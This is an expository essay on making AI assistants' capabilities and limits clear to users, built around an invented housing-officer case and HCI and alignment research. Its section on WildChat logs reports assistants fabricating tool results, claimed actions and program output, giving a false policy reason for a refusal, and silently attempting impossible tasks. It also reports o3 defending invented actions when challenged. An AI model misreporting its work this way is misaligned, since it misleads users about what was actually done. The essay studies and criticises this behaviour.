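# Making an AI system's capabilities and limits clear to its users

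## What users need to know before they can say what they want

People ask an AI assistant for what they think it can do, and they seldom discover a useful function that nobody has shown them. Human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people work with computers, has long been concerned with making a system's capabilities and limits clear to its users. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, have taken up the problem too, because a request is a poor guide to what someone wants if they don't know what else they could have asked for.

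In an invented but ordinary case, a housing officer at a city council has forty inspection reports in a folder and an AI assistant in her office software. New reports arrive every week, so she asks for a summary that updates itself. The assistant cannot do this because it runs only when she types something. It can, however, quote the sentence that supports each point in a summary and link to the page. She has to defend her findings to landlords, so this would be very useful to her, but she never asks for it because it has not occurred to her that the assistant can do it.

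Her *mental model* of the assistant, meaning her working beliefs about what it does and how, is wrong in two places. Both mistakes are about the *deployment*, which is the model as offered in one product, with that product's interface, tools, memory and instructions, rather than about the underlying language model. The same model could keep her summary current in a product that had scheduled runs and ongoing access to the folder. Whether it can do a task therefore depends on the product, so *capability* here means something a system can do in the form the user encounters.

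Limits differ by cause, and the cause decides what the user should do next.

- A **limit of access** means that the system lacks the tool, data or permission the task needs. The unwatched folder is one. Somebody may be able to grant the access.
- A **limit of ability** means that the system tries and fails, or fails too often. Some of the inspection reports are scans of handwritten notes, say, and the assistant regularly misreads the figures. She should check those figures or copy them out herself.
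- A **limit of policy** means that the system could do the task but someone has set it not to. She asks whether the council should prosecute a landlord, and the council's IT department has configured the product to decline legal questions. Rewording the question is a waste of her afternoon.

An AI system often gives the same polite apology when it lacks access to something as when a policy forbids the request, so the user has to guess the reason. When a task is beyond the system's ability, it may give no warning and return a neat table with a wrong number in it.

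### From dials to prompts

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986), the usual starting point for thinking about this, describes a mismatch between a person's goals, which are psychological, and a machine's controls and state, which are physical. Somebody has to translate between them. The user crosses the *gulf of execution*, from her goal to the machine, by forming an intention, working out which actions would achieve it and carrying them out. She crosses the *gulf of evaluation*, from the machine back to her goal, by perceiving what the machine has done, interpreting it and comparing it with what she wanted. Users can cross both gulfs by planning and learning, and designers can narrow them by building controls and displays in the terms users think in. For example, a bath with separate hot and cold taps makes the bather adjust two flows to get one temperature, whereas a single lever that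 moves in one direction for temperature and another for flow lets her set the temperature directly.

Norman's own refrigerator shows what happens when the translation fails. It had two compartments and two dials with the seemingly clear labels "freezer" and "fresh food", but each dial affected both compartments. The instructions were to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle, and by then Norman could hardly remember what he had changed. The labels and instructions gave him no model of what the dials did. He suspected that the refrigerator had only one cooling unit and one thermostat, and he thought that a plain description of the mechanism would probably have made the dials usable.

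A chat assistant has no dials to set, and typing a request is easy. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a change from invoking operations to describing outcomes. The user states the result she wants instead of picking "delete word" from a menu. But icons and menus are also *affordances*, elements of a design that show people what the system can do, and an empty text box shows them almost nothing.

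Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that language models narrow the gulf of execution but move the difficulty to forming the intention, an earlier step that interface research had mostly taken for granted. Their *gulf of envisioning* is the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt written with foresight about how the model's capabilities could produce a good result. They divide it into three gaps.

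The *capability gap* is the difficulty of setting a goal that the model can accomplish. Subramonyam and colleagues extend the idea to include the difficulty of specifying how a task should be done. For example, someone who wants two pages cut to one has to decide what to keep and which nuances matter. A user who gives this job to a model has to anticipate choices that a human writer would make while writing. The housing officer has a narrower problem, which is not knowing what the model can do, and careful planning would not solve it.

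The *instruction gap* is the difficulty of wording a request so that the model does what the user intends. Subramonyam and colleagues contrast "Write a toast for Taylor" with a request that mentions the retirement party, the toast's five-minute length, a joke and golf. They add that small changes in wording can affect a model's output far more than they would affect a human listener's understanding. They were describing the models of the time, and developers can train models to handle vague prompts better.

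The *intentionality gap* is the difficulty of knowing what to expect from the output. A user who typed only a goal has skipped the planning she would have done if she had written the text herself, so she has nothing to compare the draft with and cannot tell whether the model could do better. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this gap from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which they attribute to unclear feedback from the system. In the intentionality gap, the text may be perfectly clear, but the user lacks her own idea of what it should contain.

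Users can try again if they don't like a response, but Subramonyam and colleagues argue that each round takes time to read, and that people tend to fix on the first draft they see and polish it when they might have looked for something different. Trying again helps even less when users don't know what the assistant can do. A user who revises a plain summary ten times will get a better plain summary, but won't find out about linked quotations unless the assistant, the interface or a colleague happens to mention them.

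This framework is a theoretical account based on cognitive science and an inspection of existing tools, with no experiment to measure the size of any gap. The inspection found that the example prompts on ChatGPT's opening page hinted at possible tasks but were too coarse to plan with, though this was the interface of 2023–24. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still lists the gulf of envisioning among the core design challenges, and argues that uncertainty about what models can do has remained even as the models improved. That paper is a survey, and the research it cites for this claim mostly concerns earlier systems. The claim is still plausible, because each new capability is one more thing a user may not have heard of.

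### What a wrong picture costs

A small illustration makes the cost explicit. The numbers are made up. Suppose a plain summary of the inspection reports is worth 4 to the housing officer, a summary with linked quotations 9, and a live-updating summary 10. The live-updating one is impossible in her product. Define her loss as

loss = value of the best feasible option − value of what she obtained.

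The best feasible option is the summary with linked quotations, so the benchmark is 9. Measuring against 10 would attribute to her ignorance a shortfall that no amount of information could have prevented. If the assistant declines and she gets nothing, that counts as 0.

| What she believes | What happens | Value obtained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summaries are all there is | She asks for one and gets it | 4 | 5 |
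| Live updating is possible | She asks for it; the assistant declines and offers nothing else | 0 | 9 |
| Live updating is possible | She asks for it; the assistant returns a plain summary without comment | 4 at most | 5 or more |
| Her picture is right | She asks for linked quotations and gets them | 9 | 0 |

The silent substitution may be the worst outcome in practice, whatever the table suggests. She thinks the summary is updating itself, so a month later she quotes it to a landlord, even though the council has reinspected the property since the summary was written. If the assistant had replied "I can't watch the folder, but I can link each point to its source", the same mistaken request would have brought her to 9. A user's initial wrong belief need not do any harm if the system's reply corrects it in time.

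The officer who knows only of plain summaries is harder to help because she sees nothing go wrong. She gets an answer to her request and may well give it full marks if asked to rate it, so a satisfaction score will not show the five points.

Her choice is also poor evidence of what she prefers, because she picked the plain summary without knowing there was another option. A system that assumes she was choosing among everything feasible would infer that she prefers plain summaries to linked ones, when she actually prefers linked ones. If it then adjusts its answers to match, she becomes even less likely to come across the quotations.

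A user can also know exactly what a product can do and still fail to communicate what she wants. Suppose the officer asks for a summary with linked quotations and gets one that is eleven pages long. She presses the thumbs-down button to mean "too long", but the software treats the press as a complaint that the summary covered the wrong topic, and the next one is eleven pages about something else. If the second summary is worth 2 points to her, she has lost 7 points despite understanding the assistant's capabilities perfectly, because she didn't know what the button meant. The button has the same problem as Norman's refrigerator, where a simple control has an effect that doesn't match its apparent meaning and may take a long time to show. A *preference signal*, meaning any action from which a system infers what the user wants, works only if the system interprets it the way the user intended.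 What products actually infer from such buttons is a separate question.

### The problem as alignment researchers frame it

Alignment research has mostly adjusted models until their behaviour fits what people want. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 411 papers, most of them from January 2019 to January 2024, and argued that this is only half of alignment. Its framework has two directions. Aligning AI to humans means building people's specifications into how developers train, steer and customise a system. Aligning humans to AI concerns how people adjust their thinking and behaviour, and includes their need to understand AI in order to specify their demands better.

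Shen and colleagues explicitly include helping people to criticise AI systems in "aligning humans to AI", and much of what they describe is closer to education. The label is unfortunate because it can sound as if users should defer to AI systems. Shen and colleagues found that work on users' understanding had mostly focused on explaining AI systems' decisions, and that teaching people the general skills to use and question these systems was still under-investigated.

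Their review also distinguishes two possible goals of alignment that closely fit the housing officer's case. A system can follow her *revealed preferences*, doing what her behaviour shows she prefers, or her *informed preferences*, doing what she would want if she were rational and informed. Her behaviour points to the plain summary, and her informed preference is for linked quotations. The review notes that to identify informed preferences, researchers have to apply some corrective filter to the choices they observe, which moves them away from the evidence. Telling her about the quotations avoids part of that difficulty, because her own choice then reflects the information and nobody has to guess on her behalf.

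Terry and colleagues instead split the problem by stage of the interaction. *Specification alignment* is agreement on what the system should produce, *process alignment* is agreement on how it should do so, and *evaluation alignment* means helping the user check and understand the result. Their running example is a request for a to-do app. For specification, the coding assistant says it will build an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items. For process, it names the libraries it will use. For evaluation, it might run the code in a closed test environment so the user can see whether it works.

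Telling users what a system can do is part of specification in this scheme. Terry and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks for code in a language the model was never trained on; the assistant should tell her that it cannot write it. They accept that agreement on the specification can come before, during or after the system's action. Correcting a rough draft is often quicker for the user than answering a round of questions. But when an action is costly, risky or irreversible, they want the user to be able to check the specification first.

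The stages are less separate than they look in the scheme. Linked quotations help with evaluation because they let the officer check each point against its source. She did not know to ask for them when she specified the task, so she is less able to catch mistakes when she evaluates the result.

Ordinary testing is likely to miss all this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) builds on the same three-part scheme and classes a model that cannot communicate its limits as failing specification alignment, a deployment failure that scoring individual responses does not capture. The argument is conceptual, but the housing officer's case supports it. She would still be five points short even if every sentence of her plain summary were accurate and the model earned a perfect score for it.

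Terry and colleagues doubt that designers can accurately convey to users everything a very general system can do, since it may have countless uses, including some its developers never trained it for. Designers then have to choose which capabilities and limits to explain, which is hard to do well without knowing what users already believe.

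## How users come to misjudge what a system can do

People seldom have a specification of their assistant, so they work out what it can do from the screen, the way it writes, a few things they have tried, what they know about other people, and what colleagues tell them. Little of this is about the deployment they are using, so their expectations can end up too high or too low.

### What the screen suggests

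Users have expectations before they type anything. In an online survey reported in 2024, 45 people looked at screenshots of an unbranded chatbot, each showing a prompt but no answer. They rated 26 of these prompts for how likely the chatbot was to give correct information or achieve the goal. Factual questions, such as the capital of Portugal and the name of the current US president, got the highest ratings. Prompts that depended on files on the user's computer or on memory of earlier conversations got the lowest.

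Whether these ratings were right depends on the product. A model can name the capital of Portugal from its training data, but if the country's president has changed since training ended, the assistant needs a web search to get the name right. With files and memory, the risk is that users underestimate the assistant. Some assistants can access them, and people who assume otherwise won't ask.

The survey also varied the chatbot's look. Some respondents saw an ordinary chat window, some a black screen like a programmer's terminal, and some a page of lined paper with handwriting. Expectations hardly differed between the versions. This is weak evidence that appearance doesn't matter, because only about 15 people saw each version, and respondents did not reliably find the terminal more technical than the lined paper.

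A list of functions on the screen changes what people think. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in July 2026 with 270 US-based Reddit users. Participants saw an assistant panel beside a Reddit discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. For about half of them, the panel showed one function, a summary of the post. For the rest, it also showed topic tags and a fact-check. About half of each group also saw a short note on why the assistant had produced its output.

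Showing people three functions made them see the assistant as more versatile, with a standardised effect of 0.40. The effect on perceived intelligence was only 0.13, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The explanatory note had almost no effect on perceived intelligence (−0.02), although three quarters of the people who got it reported seeing it.

Participants took the display fairly literally. This eases the worry that a few extra labels will make an assistant look brilliant, but it also means that users may overlook functions the display leaves out. Of the participants who saw only a summary, 83% correctly reported that the assistant had performed one function. If a real product also had a fact-checker hidden in a menu, the same people would have had no reason to look for it.

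Displaying more functions also had a larger effect on people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge, though Mao and colleagues found this by screening ten relationships in the same data and treat it as exploratory. Their experiment covered one brief encounter with prepared outputs, so participants had little chance to test the assistant themselves. The questionnaire measured their impressions of the assistant, not whether their beliefs about it were correct.

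### Requests for things the assistant could not do

Chat logs show what people ask for in ordinary use. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of WildChat. This free chat service ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and collected conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. According to its public configuration, it accepted and returned only text and had no web search, file uploads, code interpreter or memory between conversations, so it could not open a link when a user asked it to.

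The team started with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. One language model flagged possible cases, a second rechecked them and a third proposed labels. An author then read every remaining conversation and accepted or rejected the labels, and three colleagues each checked a hundred of her decisions. After the team removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained. In 450 of them, the user made at least one request that required a capability the assistant lacked.

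The table shows the four common types. The last column uses scrambled internet addresses as a stand-in for users, since WildChat had no accounts.

| What the request presupposed | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Addresses that made such a request in more than one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | 221 | 25.3% | 18% (26 of 144) |
| A calculator or algebra solver | 85 | 25.9% | 9% (7 of 77) |
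| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% (7 of 70) |
| Output other than text, such as an image | 62 | 62.9% | 0% (0 of 62) |

Four other types were rare. Users referred to earlier conversations as if the assistant remembered them (8 conversations), asked it to do something on their own computer (7), expected it to know about software released after its training (6), or tried to reset the chat with a command such as "clear" (5). Some conversations contained more than one type.

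People who assumed the assistant had internet access usually pasted a link to documentation, a code repository or a dataset and asked the assistant to work from it. One user wanted a program to analyse an online weather dataset. The assistant could not see the file, so it guessed the column names, and the program crashed. When the user reported the error, the assistant advised checking that the columns existed but never mentioned that it had guessed their names. For a famous dataset about the Titanic's passengers, the assistant guessed the names correctly, probably because its training data contained many examples. A user who tried the Titanic dataset first would have had good reason to think that the assistant could read links.

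A model without a calculator often gets simple sums right, so users can't tell from a correct answer how the assistant reached it. One user asked for 56 to the power of 79, multiplied by 9,206, and received a Python script. The user learned that the assistant couldn't run Python only after asking what the script would output.

However, asking a system to do something does not prove that the user believes it can, because people sometimes try things just to see what happens. Students may also paste in a whole assignment without considering which parts the assistant can do. About 27% of the conversations that asked for images or other non-text output looked as if they might contain coursework. O'Brien and colleagues therefore call these cases potential misconceptions.

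### What users could learn from the replies

O'Brien and colleagues found five kinds of response to these requests, and some gave users much more information than others about the limit they had run into.

Explicit refusals were the clearest sign of what the assistant could not do. When it replied that it could not open web pages, some users pasted in the text they had wanted it to read. But the assistant could give the wrong reason for refusing. It told one user who wanted to extract data from a website that this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when the actual obstacle was that it had no internet access. A user who believed that reply would have had no reason to try a product with web search.

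Sometimes the assistant answered with a caveat. It would write a program to extract data from a page it had never seen, invent the names of the page's elements, and add that the real names would depend on the site. In other conversations it did a different task from the one requested, typically writing Python code instead of giving a number or a picture. Some users accepted the code, but others objected, including one who had asked for a plot and explained that it should appear in the chat window.

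The assistant also fabricated results. It claimed to have reviewed a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it presented invented output as the result of running a program. It told one user that it had set a reminder to phone someone in two days. A few users discovered such fabrications. One user, playing a chess-like game, asked the assistant to choose the rook's moves with a random function, and the assistant gave numbers that it said the function had returned. When the user questioned it several times, the assistant admitted that the numbers were "purely hypothetical examples".

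Finally, the assistant often attempted a task without mentioning any limitation. One user asked for the effective temperature of the Earth, in what looked like a homework problem. The assistant worked through the calculation and got about 0.6 kelvin, which is close to absolute zero. The usual answer is about 255 kelvin, but the user went on to the next problem.

Only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal. The rate was highest for non-text output, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest is because a text-only assistant can easily claim to have read a page but can hardly fake a picture. Users were also more likely to repeat requests for internet access. Eighteen per cent of the addresses that asked for it did so in more than one conversation, and they accounted for nearly half of all internet requests. The 62 requests for images and other non-text output came from 62 different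 addresses.

Users may correct a wrong belief about what an assistant can do when they see it fail, but keep that belief when the assistant fabricates a success. For example, someone asks the assistant to read a page, gets back a convincing but made-up summary, and concludes that it can read pages.

The logs don't establish that this happened, though. O'Brien and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that users who met a clear refusal left for another product and disappeared from the data, while users who got a fabricated answer had more reason to come back. Another possible explanation is that programmers often need to refer to web pages and seldom need a picture of a three-headed horse. The difference between types remained after an adjustment for how many conversations each address contributed, but that adjustment doesn't account for how often each person needed a page or a picture.

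The refusal rates are also rough. They come from a program that searched for phrases such as "I cannot" anywhere in the assistant's side of a conversation, so it missed gentler acknowledgements. For calculations, running code and non-text output, the labelling rules excluded users who seemed happy to receive Python code instead, which probably raised the share of refusals among the remaining cases. The counts are minimums because the second screening model discarded about half of the candidates before anyone read them. An experiment would provide much better evidence if it randomly gave users either a clear refusal or a fabricated answer and then recorded what they asked for next.

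Many products have changed since 2024. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) evaluates assistants that search the web and cite sources in their responses. Users of these assistants may reasonably paste in a link, but they need to find out whether the cited pages support the answer. Fabrication also continued after GPT-4. O'Brien and colleagues cite a technical report which found that o3, a later OpenAI model, frequently made up actions it claimed to have taken and defended those claims when users challenged it.

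### A friendly manner

The style of a reply can affect how much people believe it, even when the content is plainly wrong. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar describe a preregistered online experiment with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent one prompt from a prepared set and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026). People who got the more conversational replies were more likely to find the information credible.

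Liao and Sundar attribute users' greater trust in chatty replies to a rule of thumb they call the *negative machine heuristic*. People tend to assume that machines are mechanistic, incapable of subjective judgement and unable to detect emotions, and a chatty reply makes this assumption less likely to come to mind. But chattiness is a poor reason to believe a medical claim, since an assistant can be pleasant to talk to without knowing anything about the subject.

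The experiment also varied the help people had in checking the answer. Some had none, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and some could choose whether to click one. The icon alone did not lower trust. People who clicked a button found the false claims less credible, but where the button was optional, those who clicked it may have been more doubtful to begin with.

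The Reddit experiment suggests that a humanlike manner might lead people to trust an assistant's intentions rather than its competence. Participants who saw the assistant as more like a person tended to think that it had their interests at heart (a standardised coefficient of 0.34). Once Mao and colleagues controlled for perceived intelligence, seeing the assistant as a person was barely related to thinking it competent (0.02). These are correlations between answers to a single questionnaire, and the assistant was a panel that didn't converse. If the pattern holds for chatbots, people may accept a false answer because the assistant seems to be on their side, and a more accurate account of its abilities might not change their minds.

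### From one success to the next task

Users also learn by trying a system on some tasks, and then have to guess what the results mean for tasks they haven't tried. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these guesses with a survey. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles.

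For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would answer the other correctly. People reasonably assumed, for example, that a model's knowledge of a television sitcom had no bearing on its arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore steered the survey towards pairs that did change people's estimates, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. It predicted that people were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer (average probability 0.46) than after a right one (0.32). Revisions also depended on how hard the questions were. A wrong answer to an easy question about colour was likely to change people's estimates for a hard chemistry question, whereas a right answer made little difference.

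Someone who can do university physics can nearly always add, so it is reasonable to assume that a person who succeeds at a hard task can also do a related easier one. Mobile World Live's *Researchers seek LLM baseline in human interactions* reports that participants were less able to generalise about language models than about other people, and the models' mistakes help to explain why. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but got an almost identical puzzle wrong.

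Vafa and colleagues point out that, because of this, a better model can give worse results in use. Suppose that model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. B is at least as good as A on every question. A's user soon learns to give it only arithmetic. B's user sees it handle the harder calculus, assumes that the easier calculus is safe, and sends it equal numbers of all three. A is then right every time and B only two thirds of the time. In general,

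performance in use = the sum, over all questions, of (the share of the user's requests that are this question) × (1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not).

An ordinary test fixes the mix of questions in advance and measures only whether the model answers them correctly. In use, people choose what to ask based on what they believe the model can do, so an improvement that gives them the wrong impression can do more harm than good.

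To see whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models of the time. Their score for a single question was

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will be correct, and α is the weight on doubting the model when it is in fact wrong. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A person with a given α would use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α at 1 the threshold is 50%, and GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight, at 0.57. With α at 99 the threshold is 99%, as it might be for medical advice, and GPT-4 came last, at 0.38.

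That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored best at the 99% threshold with 0.39, but the models' scores spanned only about 0.01 on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs also came from the trained predictor, not from people who had used GPT-4. The argument that capable models can mislead their users is sound, but this measurement adds little to it. Models have since become much better at test questions of this kind, but their performance still seems uneven. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026), a theoretical synthesis, describes superhuman performance on some tasks alongside brittle failures on others. It argues that people misread these systems because they borrow their expectations from predictable machines and from human teamwork.

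Some users treat an AI system like conventional software, and others treat it like a person. Users who typed "clear" into WildChat treated a conversation like a command line. Beginners are often told to picture a language model as a new graduate who has wide general knowledge but knows nothing about their business. This helps them write prompts, because it reminds them to supply context, but it is a poor guide to which tasks will go wrong. In a March 2025 blog post, Gaynor objected to comparisons with high-school or PhD students for a similar reason, arguing that intuitions about how widely people can apply their abilities may have no relevance to a model. Assistants can also encourage the confusion. When one WildChat user discovered that a total the assistant had given was wrong, the assistant replied that manual calculations were prone to "human error".

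Results are also harder to judge in ordinary use than in the survey, which used questions with a single correct answer. People often can't tell whether what they tried has worked. O'Brien and colleagues describe older research in which people became more confident simply from seeing a spreadsheet produce values, with no indication of whether the values were right. Users can likewise count an unchecked answer as a success.

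A bad result can also mislead people. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which non-experts blamed the model for a failure that their prompt might have caused. If a wrong answer changes people's minds more than a right one, a single silly mistake could put them off tasks the assistant does well. The housing officer who sees it misread a handwritten figure might stop giving it typed reports too.

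### Stories and slogans

What users hear from each other about a system was usually true of some version of it at some point, but may not be true of the one they have. In an interview study cited by O'Brien and colleagues, developers said they learned what their tools could do partly from other users' experiences. But people can use the same name for different deployments. When OpenAI released a Python interpreter for GPT-4 in 2023, it was at first an optional feature for paying subscribers and only later became a default. A subscriber who told a colleague that ChatGPT could run code was right about her own account, but the colleague's account might not have had the feature.

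People also shorten this sort of advice into slogans. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) calls these slogans *folk theories*, meaning informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology. Each one presents something true about language models as if it were a complete explanation.

| Belief | What is true in it | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text | A finished product may add further training and tools |
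| Models produce the average of the internet | They learn broad patterns from a huge body of text | Prompts and settings change what a model draws from those patterns |
| Models only repeat memorised text | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | They also recombine what they have learned |
| The assistant remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model itself does not change during a chat | The product may store information separately and reuse it later |
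| Later training only adds a removable safety filter | Later training steers a model towards answers that people rate as helpful and harmless | It alters the same internal values that hold the model's knowledge and skills |
| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks well without humanlike minds | Competence at a task is different from having beliefs or aims of one's own |

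The first three beliefs tend to make people expect too little. The beliefs about memory and understanding each have a version that overestimates the system and one that underestimates it, and which is less accurate depends on the product. Someone who believes that assistants forget everything would have been right about WildChat but would be wrong about an assistant that keeps notes on its users. The belief about later training is about how developers build models and has less to do with what a user might ask for.

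Lin sorts these beliefs but doesn't count how many users hold each one. The paper cites user studies in which people confused generating an answer with searching for one, or misunderstood what different kinds of memory store. Its own examples come from academic publishers, whose AI policies Lin examined as they stood on 1 April 2026. SAGE warned authors that some models might have been trained only on data up to a certain year, and so might have too little information about a topic. Lin objects that the information available to a product also depends on whether it can look things up. SAGE's warning isn't false, because it covers only "some" models, but an author who applies it to an assistant with web search will expect too little of the assistant.

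This is indirect evidence of outdated expectations, since a publisher's policy may not match what its authors believe. Another hint is that respondents to the 2024 survey put memory across conversations near the bottom of their list. Anyone who still assumes a product lacks this memory will underestimate it if the feature has since been added. Direct evidence of people expecting too little is much scarcer than evidence of people expecting too much, partly because of how researchers look for it. O'Brien and colleagues could find requests for missing capabilities because users had typed them. Users don't request features they don't know about, so in a chat log the housing officer's plain summary would look like a success.

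## How designers find out what to disclose

The housing officer will probably learn about linked quotations only if someone on the product team decides to show them to her, and that person may not know much more about the model than she does. Often, one company trains the language model and another builds the office assistant. The assistant's designers have to find out what the model can do, first in general and then in their product, before they can tell anyone else.

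For *Designerly Understanding* (2023), Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed 23 people who work on AI products, mostly designers and mostly at one large technology company. Twelve said they or their teams often used models from outside suppliers, and five could not recall where some of their models had come from. One designer, who joined a project after the product manager had fixed the specifications, mapped out the ideal customer journey and then discovered that the technology could not support all of it.

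### From the developer's tests to the screen

Developers summarise what they know about a model in a *model card*, a document with standard headings such as performance, intended uses and potential pitfalls. With their most capable models, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish longer *system cards*, which focus heavily on safety tests, such as tests of whether the model could help someone break into a computer network. These results are very important for decisions about releasing a model, but they are little help to a designer writing one line of guidance for a housing officer.

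A more modest document, Microsoft's Transparency Note for a summarisation model, contains more that a designer could use. Liao and colleagues gave their participants a modified version of it. The model picks sentences out of a document and does not write new ones. Suppose the council's assistant ran on this model. The left-hand column below comes from the note, and the other two contain illustrative examples.

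| In the Transparency Note | What the product team must still find out | What the officer could read on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns sentences from the document, with the position of each | Whether the product keeps the positions | "Each point is a sentence from the report. Click to see it in place." |
| Accuracy may be lower for conversations and transcripts | Whether inspectors file interview transcripts | "Summaries of interviews are less reliable." |
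| Accuracy may be lower for text that contains errors | How well the product reads scanned handwriting | "Check any figures from handwritten notes." |
| A person should review the source in high-impact cases | What the council decides on the basis of a summary | "Read the full report before you act on it." |
| Each sentence has a score from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the main idea | Whether users would mistake relevance for accuracy | Probably nothing |

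The score is a good example of information better left off the screen. A sentence about damp may be central to a report and still be wrong, but a "0.9" beside it would look like a 90% chance of being right.

Some information gets lost at every step. Developers run many tests but publish averages or general warnings, so a designer who reads that accuracy "may be lower" doesn't learn how often the model will miss the point of an inspection report. The product company then adds its own instructions, tools and memory, so a model card doesn't show whether a given product has web search switched on or can watch a folder. The card is mainly useful for limits of ability. To learn about limits of access and policy, the designer has to ask the engineers who built the product and the people who configured it, such as the council's IT department.

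Information is next lost inside the product company. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed often relied on notes from product managers or model developers, and many had no way to try a model themselves. Finally, the screen may have room for only a sentence. Ten of the 23 participants tried to bring information from the documentation into their designs for users but struggled to put it into a usable form. One suggested a pop-up that would mention "certain limitations" and link to the documentation, which would send the officer to the same text that the designer had found hard to use.

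### Designers can misjudge models too

Liao and colleagues also watched each participant spend up to 25 minutes designing a feature for a social media platform whose users were sharing articles they had not understood. Participants had the modified note and a spreadsheet of 20 articles with the model's summaries.

Only five of the 23 participants said they understood the model well. Participants could mostly follow the documentation but had trouble working out what it meant for their own users. For example, a summary could be accurate but too long for the space or too slow to arrive, and the limitations section did not cover such failures. Several participants wanted test results broken down by type of article, which would have shown them where to expect trouble.

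Nine participants dealt with uncertainty by designing different behaviour for different conditions, such as applying the model only to long articles or blocking poor summaries before anyone saw them. This can work better than a warning. If the council's assistant refused to summarise handwritten scans, the officer would not have to remember to check their figures. But the designer would have turned something the assistant does badly into something it isn't allowed to do, and the officer would still need to know why some reports had no summary.

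The six participants with the least experience of designing for AI were more confident than the others and looked at less evidence. Five of them didn't examine several example summaries, compared with two of the other 17. Three of the six still felt they understood the model well, also compared with two of the 17. These groups are tiny, and Liao and colleagues don't generalise from them, but the results are a reminder that a designer's mental model can also be wrong, and that a mistake at this stage reaches every user of the product.

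Liao and colleagues recommend that designers question models directly, using their own examples. This has become easier since the interviews, because anyone can try many language models in a chat window. But the chat window is a different deployment, so the council's supplier would learn more by running real inspection reports through its own assistant. It might also use the methods researchers are developing to discover capabilities automatically.

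### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

The best-known advice on what to show users comes from *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which condenses two decades of recommendations into 18 short rules. The team collected 168 candidates from companies, public articles and academic papers, and grouped them into 35 concepts. They removed concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI. This left 20 guidelines, which eleven team members tried out on 13 products or features and then revised to 18.

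Next, 49 practitioners looked for cases where 20 popular products followed or broke the guidelines. The products included music services, email programs and voice assistants. After cleaning the data, the team had 785 responses: 313 cases of a product following a guideline, 277 of breaking one, 89 in between and 106 where the practitioner thought the guideline did not apply. The team reworded nine guidelines in response, and 11 experts compared the old and new versions.

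Six of the guidelines directly concern what users need to know about capabilities, errors, feedback, consequences and updates.

| Subject | Guideline | An example the practitioners found |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. Make clear what the system can do | An activity tracker displays everything it measures |
| Error rates | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | A music service introduces songs with "we think you'll like" |
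| Updates | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | A music service changes the list below the chosen song and leaves the one above alone |
| Feedback | 15. Encourage granular feedback | An email user can mark a message as important when the software has not |
| Consequences of actions | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | A social network tells users that hiding an advert will affect future adverts |
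| Updates | 18. Notify users about changes | A navigation app points out important new features |

Guidelines 1 and 2 began as a single rule, "Set appropriate expectations". Even after the final rewording, five of the 11 experts found them hard to tell apart. But the officer needs both, because she could know that her assistant reads handwriting without knowing that it regularly gets the figures wrong.

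The products in the study did much better on Guideline 1 than on Guideline 2. Amershi and colleagues class the first as widely implemented and the second as relevant but not widely implemented, along with the guidelines on explaining the system's behaviour (11) and giving users overall control of it (17). One practitioner noted that a voice assistant gave no indication of its quality beyond "Hi, how can I help?" Even the phrase "we think you'll like" counted as a clear application of Guideline 2, although a listener can't learn from it how often the suggestions are bad.

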